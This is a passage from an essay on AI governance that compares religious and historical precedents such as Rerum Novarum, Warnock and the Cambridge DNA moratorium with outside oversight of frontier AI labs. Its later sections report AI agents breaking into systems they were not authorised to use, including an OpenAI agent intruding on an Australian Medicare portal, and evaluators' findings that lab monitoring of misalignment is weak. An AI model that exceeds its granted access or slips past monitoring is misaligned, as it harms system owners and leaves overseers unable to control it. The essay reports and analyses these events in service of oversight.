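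Sam Altman suggested in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*. If 30 out of 100 people think IVF is always wrong, 30 accept it only with the couple's own sperm and eggs, and 40 also accept it with donors, then 70 would allow some IVF and 60 would forbid donors. Following the majority on each question would allow IVF only without donors, a position that 70 of the 100 people reject.

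The signatories of the Rome Call agreed on words like "transparency" and "inclusion", but almost nobody opposes these, and they don't settle what to tell the couple. The chatbot doesn't need one answer, though. It can explain each tradition's position accurately and help the couple think within their own faith, or outside any. Representatives of each tradition can then say whether it describes them fairly, without having to agree with one another.

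This doesn't work for every decision. Calder has to release its model or hold it back, and two answers won't do.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, argues that companies may be treating religion as a rule book they can extract moral principles from. That view fits religions built around a scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but distorts faiths that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religion, says that the people who practised Buddhism and Hinduism did not think of them as clearly bounded religions before European scholars arrived. Paolo Carozza, a member of Meta's Oversight Board who studies Catholic social thought, worries that an AI "throws it all together" and makes sense of none of it.

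Anthropic answers that it isn't trying to align Claude with any one tradition, and that it wants to learn "how good character actually forms". This partly meets Keane's objection, because character is not a list of rules. But religious communities form character through years of worship, family life and correction by people who know the person. Anthropic can't put Claude through that process. It can only use descriptions of it, such as a monk's account of how monasteries form good people, and a description is closer to a rule book than Anthropic would probably like.

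A company that picks its own religious advisers will also tend to hear from people with academic posts, good English and some sympathy for the project. Invitations to Anthropic's first meetings came by various routes, and one guest heard through a friend of a friend after the company asked for names, according to Scientific American. Anthropic doesn't list the traditions it has consulted, so outsiders can't easily see who is missing. A published list and a rule that each religious community chooses its own representative would deal with much of this, but neither would settle who speaks for believers who disagree with their leaders.

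### Distraction and publicity

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence and served as a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called the talks a distraction "at best". She fears they divert attention from more important things, which The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* interprets as regulation, power and control over AI systems. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects that the companies treat building the systems as a given and ask religious leaders only how to make them good.

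The objection is strongest against the Faith-AI Covenant. Shields, who runs a firm that advises companies and governments on AI, argued for it partly on the ground that "regulation can't keep up with this", which suggests relying on moral dialogue where law fails. If the norms appear and Congress decides it needn't act, the dialogue will have been a harmful distraction from regulation.

The objection is much weaker against the Church. The bishops met with the companies and went to Congress later the same day, and Leo has called for law and independent oversight since May. He told the scientists in October that people may have to reject some applications of AI altogether, which partly answers Baker's question. The contact with companies may even have made the bishops better lobbyists. Cantú said he had learned everything he knew about AI in the five months before September.

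Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's liaison to American faith groups, sees "some aspect of PR" in the companies' approach to religion. He said the companies "broke too many things and too many people", but he also credits some of their staff with earnest questioning. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, is more critical of the industry's religious language, which he thinks some leaders use to attract attention and investment. Anthropic held most of its meetings in the year it sold shares to the public.

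The guests' belief that Anthropic was sincere is weak evidence against this, because a sincere company also benefits from the publicity. How the company responds to unwelcome advice is a better test. When OpenAI experimented with public input, it published the proposals it refused. Anthropic could likewise list what its religious guests asked for, what it changed and what it turned down. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the clergy changed Claude's values or only made them look more respectable.

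### A critic with failures of its own

The Catholic Church asks AI companies to accept outside checks, but for decades it failed to stop priests from abusing children. Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, treats this as a serious difficulty and blames secrecy, obedience and deference to the clergy, which kept the Church from learning what many of its members knew. A 1985 report described the abuse as widespread, but when John Paul II first formally addressed the crisis eight years later, he spent a paragraph condemning media sensationalism. The Church faced the scale of the problem only after the Boston Globe's investigation in 2002.

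Hurley nevertheless thinks Leo is right to speak, partly because he admits the Church's failures and has thanked journalists for helping it reform. The Church's history also supports Leo's argument about AI companies, because many people inside it meant well, yet it could not correct itself until outsiders published what they had found. Olah says something similar about the AI labs.

The same history counts against guiding anyone through private meetings, because the Globe's reporters were free to publish what they found. The scholars who signed Anthropic's agreements cannot reveal its unpublished research, and bishops who meet companies under Chatham House rules cannot tell the public which company said what.

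The Church's own reforms are unfinished. In June Leo approved new statutes for the Vatican's child protection commission, which former members and survivors had criticised for lacking enforcement power (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV approves new statutes for child protection commission*). A company could reasonably ask why it should accept an inspector with powers that the Vatican was slow to give its own commission. The question would embarrass the Vatican, but it wouldn't justify refusing the inspector, because patients at risk from Calder's model need protection whatever the Church has done.

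### Religion and the secular state

About three in ten American adults have no religious affiliation, and many countries require their governments to stay neutral between faiths and between belief and unbelief. A state that gave a church authority over AI would impose one group's religious judgment on everyone else.

The strongest version of religious oversight, a statute letting bishops or an interfaith council veto Calder's release, would almost certainly fail in American courts because it would give governmental power to religious bodies. The Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law for that reason in 1982. The law let churches and schools block a liquor licence for any premises within 500 feet, and a church in Cambridge had used it against a restaurant called Grendel's Den.

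Clergy may, however, advise the government by testifying to Congress, lobbying and writing to the president as freely as a union or a trade association, and the government may hear them alongside secular ethicists. The ethical council that Moore and Rodriguez proposed could be lawful if Trump appointed people of many views, but it would be harder to defend if he chose only ministers who thought, as the two wrote, that he led the world "by Divine Providence".

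Britain, unlike the United States, reserves seats in its legislature for clergy. The 26 Church of England bishops in the House of Lords could vote on an AI bill, but so could several hundred other members, and the elected House of Commons can usually override the Lords.

The constitutional ban on establishing a religion binds the American government, not private companies, so Anthropic may consult whichever faiths it likes. But the ban becomes a problem when a public school or state hospital buys the model. If Claude answered a pupil's moral questions from one tradition's point of view, the school would be teaching that tradition with public money. A secular school board could quote Leo's demand in August, reported by the National Catholic Reporter, that no one ideology should dictate an AI system's values.

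## Rerum Novarum and other precedents

Most religious bodies that talk to AI companies can only advise them, but Leo XIV has a major precedent for thinking that such advice can matter. He took his name from Leo XIII, who issued the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. Schneider credits it with helping to reshape economic policy around workers' rights, from European social democracy to President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal reforms of the 1930s. In *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* (2012), however, the church historian Michael Walsh argues that the encyclical's fame as "the workers' charter" rests on a false story.

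### What Leo XIII asked for

In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII traced the misery of workers partly to the loss of the craft guilds. He wrote that nothing had replaced them, so each worker faced his employer alone, and that a few rich men had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself".

Leo XIII argued at length against the socialist proposal to abolish private property. If a worker saves his wages and buys a plot of land, he wrote, the land is only his wages in another form, so abolition would rob the people it was meant to help. He wanted the law to help as many people as possible become owners. He also thought inequality was natural, and called it a great mistake to believe that classes must be enemies.

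Leo rejected the common view that any wage a worker freely accepts is fair. He granted that labour is personal, because a man's strength is his own to sell, and that on this ground alone he could accept any price. But labour is also necessary, because a poor man can't live without what it earns, and he has a duty to stay alive. If food and rent cost 12 shillings a week and every mill in town pays 10, a man who takes the 10 to avoid hunger is a victim of "force and injustice". Leo concluded that a wage must support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", whatever the two sides agreed.

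Leo preferred that associations or boards settle wages, hours and factory safety, with the state called on only if needed. He held that people have a natural right to form such associations, which the state may not abolish. They could consist of workers alone or of workers and employers together, and they should put religion and morality first. He was much less favorable to strikes, and wanted the law to remove their causes before they broke out.

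Leo XIII held that the state had a duty to step in when a class suffered harm that nothing else could prevent. He thought the poor had a special claim to its protection, because the rich can usually protect themselves. He asked for shorter hours in mines and for young children to be kept out of factories, but said the law should go no further than was needed to remedy the harm.

Others drafted Rerum Novarum for Leo XIII. According to Walsh, the first draft came from a Jesuit, Matteo Liberatore, who held that the earth's goods belonged first to everyone and that private property came second. Cardinal Tommaso Zigliara's revision made private property an absolute right and set a lower standard for wages than Liberatore, who had wanted a wage that could support a family. On property, Leo XIV's 2026 letter is closer to Liberatore's draft than to Rerum Novarum, whose anniversary it marked.

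### Unions and parties

Unions existed in Britain long before 1891, and Parliament had given them legal protection in 1871, so the encyclical can't have founded the labour movement. Walsh thinks that even Catholic unions arose because the Church forbade Catholics to associate with non-Catholics, not because of the encyclical.

In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII told Christian workers to form their own associations rather than join ones that endangered their faith. Christian unions, with mostly Catholic members, appeared in Germany from 1894 and had about 340,000 members by 1913, when the socialist unions had about 2.5 million. The encyclical probably brought some Catholics into unions who would otherwise have stayed out. But it also helped to divide them from other workers, which Walsh suggests may have damaged the workers' cause.

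The link to Catholic parties is weaker. Germany's Centre Party dates from 1870, and Walsh says one reason for writing the encyclical was the fear that the party's members would drift into socialism. In 1901 Leo told Catholics not to give the phrase "Christian democracy" a political meaning. The priest Luigi Sturzo founded the Italian People's Party only in 1919, under another pope.

### The American minimum wage

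The best evidence for influence on law concerns John A. Ryan, a priest from Minnesota whose doctoral thesis, *A Living Wage* (1906), took up the question Leo had raised. The online exhibit *Who Was John A. Ryan* credits him with model minimum-wage bills for Minnesota and Wisconsin, and with testifying for them in both states. According to Commonweal, the first Minnesota attempt failed, but a revised bill passed in 1913. By the end of that year nine states had minimum-wage laws, most of which covered only women and minors.

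Another priest, Edwin O'Hara, chaired the committee whose work led to Oregon's 1913 minimum-wage law for women, the first effective one in the country, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia. A state commission set wages industry by industry and posted its orders in workplaces. An employer who disobeyed risked a fine of $25 to $100 and up to three months in jail. Frank Stettler, a box manufacturer, sued, arguing that the law violated freedom of contract, the view of wages that Leo had disputed. The US Supreme Court divided evenly in 1917, which left the law standing.

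The encyclical clearly led to Ryan's thesis, the thesis to a bill, and the bill to a law with penalties, but such laws had other sources too. Prasch (2010), in *Monsignor John Ryan on the ethics and economics of minimum wage legislation*, points out that the American laws copied earlier ones in Australia, New Zealand and England, and that Massachusetts passed the first in 1912. Most of the Americans who came to reform through religion were Protestants, according to *Strange Bedfellows* (2011), a study of Ryan's part in the movement. Many of Ryan's other proposals, such as an eight-hour day, also predated his programme.

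The encyclical may have had a second, indirect influence through Australia. In 1907 the judge Henry Higgins set a basic wage there by asking what would keep a worker's family in "frugal comfort". An early English translation of Leo's sentence on wages had used nearly the same words, and some historians think Higgins borrowed them. If they are right, the encyclical's ideas had reached well beyond the Catholic Church, since Higgins was the son of a Methodist minister.

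Later events in the United States are a better test of causation than the laws of 1913. In 1919 Ryan wrote a programme of reform that the American bishops issued in their own name. Within a few years the country had turned against reform, and many Catholics disowned the programme. The Supreme Court struck down a minimum-wage law for women in 1923. It reversed itself in 1937, and Congress passed a national minimum wage the following year. Ryan and the encyclical were there throughout, so neither can explain why the minimum wage succeeded in 1913, failed in the 1920s and succeeded again in 1938. The Depression, strikes and Roosevelt's majorities in Congress explain it much better. Ryan contributed by having the argument and the draft bills ready when the politics allowed.

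### Mondragon

In 1941 a young priest, José María Arizmendiarrieta, arrived in Mondragon, a Basque town that the Spanish Civil War had left with severe unemployment. He first organised a technical school, and in 1956 some of its graduates founded a worker-owned factory. The groups that grew from it now include nearly 300 companies with about 80,000 workers, according to *Christian keys in the Mondragon cooperative movement* (González Enciso, 2026).

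Schneider calls Mondragon "a direct result" of the encyclical. The priest did study it closely, as Church Life Journal's *The Priest at the End of the Search for a Third Way* confirms. But he also studied Pius XI's 1931 encyclical and the French philosophers Jacques Maritain and Emmanuel Mounier, and he thought he could revive an older Basque tradition of solidarity. Leo had recommended wider ownership but had not described a factory run by its workers. *Rerum Novarum* was one of several direct influences on Mondragon, which was founded 65 years later.

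Unlike the minimum wage, Mondragon gave thousands of people a better employer without requiring any existing employer to change. The AI co-operatives that Schneider promotes do not require that either.

### Strikes, votes and earlier laws

Governments had begun to regulate factories generations before Leo wrote. In 1802 Britain limited the hours of apprentices in textile mills and asked local magistrates to appoint two visitors to check each mill, one of them a clergyman. The visitors were unpaid and mostly ineffective. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and provided for four salaried inspectors with power to enter the mills. Four inspectors were very few for thousands of mills, but they could prosecute, and their reports gave Parliament evidence for stronger laws. Evangelical Protestants such as Lord Ashley led much of the campaign in Parliament,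 so religious conviction helped to change the industry through legislation.

Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck hoped these would win workers away from the Social Democrats, whose organisations he had banned in 1878. The Social Democrats could still stand for parliament, and in 1890 they won more votes than any other party. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a study of automation past and present, places Bismarck's insurance among the reforms that came with the growth of unions and collective bargaining.

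Strikes had also drawn the Church's attention to the subject. Cardinal Henry Manning helped to settle the London dock strike of 1889, and the fame this brought him helped lead to the encyclical. In the United States, Cardinal James Gibbons had persuaded the Vatican not to condemn the Knights of Labor, a large union with many Catholic members. Hannum (2011), in *Rerum roots*, argues that Gibbons's support for the union helped lay the groundwork for the encyclical. In 1890 the German emperor, William II, called an international conference on labour protection and invited the pope, which according to Walsh spurred Leo on.

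On this evidence, organised workers and worried governments influenced the pope at least as much as he influenced them. Irish Jesuits' *A retrospective on Rerum Novarum* describes an English reader who was unimpressed by the encyclical in the first decade of the twentieth century, because law and trade unions had already secured much of what it recommended, but who later came to think it a masterpiece.

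### What the encyclical added

The encyclical changed the minds of Catholics more than anyone else's. *The Reception of Leo XIII's Labor Encyclical in America, 1891–1919* (1945) describes Catholic reformers who had been at work for a generation and met "unyielding resistance" from powerful Catholics. Some opponents were protecting their own interests, and others sincerely thought that reform would bring upheaval. Catholics had also disagreed about whether the state should intervene at all. A series of congresses at Liège supported intervention, and a congress at Angers in 1890 opposed it. After 1891 a priest who testified for a wage bill could tell his critics that the pope agreed with him in principle. According to *The Pope's Social Encyclical*, Pius XI admitted forty years later that some Catholics had still been suspicious of Leo's teaching.

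Koç (2026), in *The Belated Manifesto Of Catholic Social Teaching*, concludes that Leo XIII gave international standing to movements that were already active rather than inventing a new system. Koç also thinks the Church acted mainly to protect its own authority, as it was losing workers to socialism and atheism. Koç may be right about the motive, but the letter could still help others, such as a priest in Oregon, even if the Church acted out of self-interest.

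Drake (2025) argues in *What Rerum Novarum Did and Did Not Do for the American Labor Movement* that the encyclical helped unions in the United States win public recognition. Business leaders also used its attack on socialism to discredit labour's wider demands, above all in the Red Scares after the two world wars. Drake therefore holds the encyclical partly responsible for American workers' difficulty in gaining power beyond the workplace.

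Both sides can quote *Rerum Novarum*, so its effect has depended a great deal on its interpreters. In Britain the Dominican priest Vincent McNabb popularised a reading that moved the emphasis from defending property to redistributing it, according to *The Pressing Question of the Hour*. Georgetown University's *KI Director Reflects on 125th Anniversary of Rerum Novarum* argues that Catholic teaching shaped the outlook of American union leaders from Philip Murray in the 1930s to Cesar Chavez in the 1960s. This is plausible, but the influence is hard to measure because nobody knows what Murray or Chavez would have done without it.

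### A city that paused its universities

Three later cases are easier to judge, because each had a definite beginning and somebody either adopted the advice or didn't.

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines that June, but they bound only federally funded researchers.

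Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings, and in July the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier work, which it later extended. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed it. The city then appointed a review board of eight residents, among them a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer and a former mayor. The members, none of whom did this kind of research, questioned scientists on both sides for several months.

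In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with stricter precautions than the federal ones and a city committee to oversee it. In February the council made this law for every laboratory in the city, however it was funded. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. This is only weak evidence that regulation helped the industry, since the two universities would have attracted companies anyway, but it shows that the rules didn't drive the field away.

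The board is good evidence against the claim that ordinary people can't judge a new technology, but it had unusual advantages. The scientists disagreed in public, so the residents could hear each side test the other's claims, and the subject changed little while they studied it.

### A committee that drew a line

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. The technique left spare embryos that scientists wanted to study. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that could only make recommendations. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers and a professor of theology.

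In 1984 the Warnock committee proposed that researchers should need a licence from a new public authority, and that nobody should keep a living embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, the first trace of the body's axis appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed all research on embryos. Warnock wanted a limit that people who disagreed could accept and that anyone could check by counting days. She never claimed that it settled the moral question.

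Warnock's proposal nearly failed. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, and its opponents stopped it only by using up the available time. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists campaigned for the law Warnock had proposed, which Parliament passed in 1990. A researcher who breaks the 14-day limit can go to prison for up to ten years. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has licensed clinics and laboratories since 1991.

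The scientists accepted the limit partly because they feared Powell's ban and partly because it did not prevent any work they could do at the time. Nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for close to 14 days until 2016, when two teams reached 12 or 13. The limit held for more than thirty years, but researchers began to press for a new one as soon as they could reach it. In 2024 the authority itself backed an extension to 28 days.

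### A letter the government could decline

In May 1983 the American Catholic bishops voted 238 to 9 to approve *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. They had published two earlier drafts for criticism and had heard from senior officials, including the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger. They opposed any first use of nuclear weapons, accepted deterrence only as a step towards disarmament, and called for a verifiable agreement with the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying new systems.

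The American Catholic bishops could address about 50 million Catholics but had no formal power over weapons. The day after their vote, the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution for a nuclear freeze. The government continued its MX missile program, put new missiles in Western Europe in November 1983, and has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated the 1987 treaty that removed the missiles from Western Europe. Some historians partly credit the wider peace movement for Reagan's willingness to negotiate, but the bishops were only one part of that movement.

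This case most closely resembles the contest between AI companies. American officials could tell the bishops that restraint would only hand the lead to a rival, and Calder's managers might give a critic the same answer.

### What the effective cases had

| | Who intervened | Who could enforce the advice | What an inspector could check | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1913 | A priest and a consumers' league | A state commission | Wages, hours and conditions | A minimum wage for women |
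| Cambridge, 1976–77 | A mayor and eight residents | The city council | Laboratories in one city | Stricter precautions, in city law |
| Warnock, 1982–90 | A government committee | Parliament, then a regulator | Clinics, laboratories and the age of an embryo | Licences and a 14-day limit |
| US bishops, 1983 | A national conference of bishops | The federal government, which declined | Missiles, if both countries agreed to it | Public debate, but no change in policy that can be traced to the letter |

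The bishops consulted as widely as Warnock did, and their letter was at least as careful, so the quality of the argument doesn't explain the different results. In the other three cases, a public authority was willing to turn the advice into an order and could see whether people obeyed it. The same difference existed in Britain's mills between the unpaid visitors of 1802 and the inspectors of 1833.

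A pause also helped. The Cambridge board was slow and had a great deal to learn, but the experiments were on hold while it worked. Warnock's committee had a natural pause, because embryos could not yet be kept alive up to the limit it recommended.

Four cases can't establish a rule, and there are exceptions. Union contracts have changed industries without a new statute, because the workers could stop production until the employer agreed. Moral argument may also change a profession's habits slowly, with no specific date to list in a table.

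### Whether AI offers the same conditions

In 1889 the London dockers could strike and leave ships unloaded. The nurses who use Calder's model can refuse to work with it, but Calder doesn't employ them and would lose only one customer. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and a company whose product does the strikers' jobs needs them less each year. Engineers at the frontier companies are the exception, though their July letter on pacing caused their employers no loss.

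CEPA, a Washington think tank whose journal compared the two encyclicals, stresses that the mills of 1891 stood in Manchester and Pittsburgh, where governments could tax and regulate their owners and organised workers could confront them. AI companies work across borders, so national rules may be too weak.

This is right about finished models, since a thief or an open release can put one in any country within hours. It is less convincing about building models, because a handful of mostly American companies train the most capable ones in enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than a cotton mill. Inspectors more often have trouble knowing what to look for, since a model's danger has no measure as clear as an embryo's age.

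Nineteenth-century industry also crossed national borders. Governments feared that factory laws would hand business to foreign competitors, so the emperor called his conference in 1890, but it produced only recommendations. In 1906 several European countries agreed at Bern to stop making, importing and selling matches that contained white phosphorus, which rotted the jaws of the workers who made them. A manufacturer who moved abroad would therefore lose those markets. A similar ban on selling unsafe models would put some pressure on Brandt even if it were foreign, though it wouldn't cover a model that Brandt used only at home.

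The technologies in these precedents changed more slowly than AI. The British act of 1833 came about sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mills, and the Warnock law came six years after the report. Frontier companies replace their models within months. Cambridge passed its law seven months after its first hearing, but it paused the work in the meantime. An outside body that can't pause Calder's work will usually be advising on a model that Calder has already replaced.

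**A law ready to adopt the advice.** AI is better placed on this point than the rest of the comparison suggests. Congress already has three proposals, and company heads have asked for limits. Like the British scientists of the 1980s, some of them may prefer a moderate law now to a harsher one after a disaster. But the companies have to worry that a rival will win the race if they accept limits, and Warnock's scientists did not have that worry about stopping at 14 days.

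### How far the comparison with 1891 holds

The comparison doesn't depend on Leo XIII having caused the welfare state. Schneider calls Leo's encyclical "more of a vision than a detailed plan", and says the new one will matter only if people experiment with policies and businesses that put it into practice. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which compares AI with industrialisation but doesn't discuss popes, concludes that outcomes depend less on what the technology can do than on bargaining power and the institutions that govern it. If that was true of steam and is true of AI, who should hold power is the right question to argue about.

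*The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) notes that industrial machines injured people immediately and visibly, while AI threatens privacy and personal agency in subtler ways. Campaigners could show Parliament injuries such as crushed hands, which needed no expert explanation. The difference holds for a biased ranking that makes one patient wait longer, but it is much smaller for an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. Visible harms may therefore be regulated long before subtle ones, though Leo XIV wrote mostly about the subtle ones.

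Critics who stress the limits of moral teaching can point to the older example of just war theory. CEPA notes that Augustine and Thomas Aquinas set out when a war could be just, but their theory needed princes, parliaments and finally international law to become more than doctrine.

The historians' criticism weakens the popular story more than it weakens Leo XIV's letter. *Rerum Novarum* gave people already inside legislatures, unions and parishes a reason to act and an answer to their opponents, but it did not create unions and minimum wages by itself. The new encyclical therefore doesn't have to do so much to deserve the comparison. It could have the same kind of influence as the older letter, and the American bishops' lobbying in September may be an early example.

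The slow timeline is harder to repeat. Ryan's thesis came 15 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Oregon's law 22 years after it, and the national minimum wage 47 years after it. At that pace, the first state law to grow out of *Magnifica Humanitas* would arrive in 2048. Leo XIV's supporters will have to work mainly with existing bills, just as Ryan borrowed from Australia instead of waiting for a Catholic law.

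## Whether outsiders can learn enough in time

The eight residents on the Cambridge review board could hear scientists argue both sides for months while the experiments were on hold. People outside a frontier AI company rarely have those advantages. The company holds the information about its models, few outsiders can interpret it, and it changes every few months. Each obstacle needs its own remedy, since a law requiring Calder to open its records would not teach senators how to interpret them.

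### What evaluators see, and what they may publish

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low. It published a redacted version and gave the internal one to METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes described their work for METR as "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal report to go on.

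METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because the company's safeguards or alignment training worked. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

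Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Still, someone who read only the public report would probably have felt safer than METR did. METR's reason matters as well as its conclusion, because a model that is safe only because it is weak may stop being safe when it becomes more capable.

METR later saw much more but could publish less of it. It spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with access to test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but readers have to take most of the reasoning behind that figure on trust, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on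 the cusp of RSI?*

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a second evaluator or a government institute, which could read it in confidence and report whether it agreed with METR.

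Companies have agreed to quite different terms for outside evaluations. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to test how it monitors its agents, and they found several flaws. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

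Outside review can also make a company examine its own records more closely. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

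### Ninety-seven days in Australia

A company can't report an incident until it notices it. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

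The public learned of the break-in after 97 days. OpenAI did not know about it for up to 54 of those days. The company then took 29 days to tell the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government took another 14 days to tell the public.

The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the portal held aggregate statistics, that OpenAI found no evidence its agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the government had missed an intrusion into its own website, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that investigators would also examine why it had done so.

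A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Anthropic's June framework proposed 15 days for reporting serious incidents. If that period ran from the day OpenAI recorded the breach, the government would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would have been shorter only if the company had monitored its agents more closely or the government had monitored its portal.

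### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

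Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Both statements appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

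According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI answered that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI did not publish what else the three had done, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But even if OpenAI was right to do so here, its other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. Written rules on what employees may share with evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who answer evaluators' questions.

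### Who can interpret the evidence

Even if Calder published everything, most people couldn't judge whether its safety tests were any good, and specialists might disagree. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and range of answers, and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

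It also pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A careful accountant could have caught that mistake, but judging how much the survey could prove took experience with similar surveys.

By November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The threshold question was harder to settle, since METR thought that Anthropic's twofold speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

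Few people have the training for this work, and many of them know one another. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) points out that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, whom it describes as Dario Amodei's former housemate. The article's talk of a "globalist movement" is not evidence, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the charge that it is a friendly auditor. But it is reasonable to worry that evaluators who share a background with the people they evaluate may also share their blind spots, which is a good reason to have several evaluators with different backgrounds.

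Outsiders can also bring skills that AI researchers lack. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who say they have no special knowledge of AI but have spent much of their careers examining claims of environmental catastrophe. They advise asking for the steps that would lead from a technology to a disaster and the assumptions behind any precise-looking probability. A legislator could ask Calder for both without knowing how to train a model. The writers' judgment that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were not acting of their own volition is less reliable, because it depends on how the agents work.

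### Five doublings in eighteen months

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would take 18 months to start. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR how much models change in that time. They measured a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts, and found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

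If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in eighteen months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, so at that rate the models in use when the act's main measures began would manage tasks of about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

The doubling time looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A 10% error would still put the factor anywhere from 23 to 47. The horizons are much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but on this trend an error of that size shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

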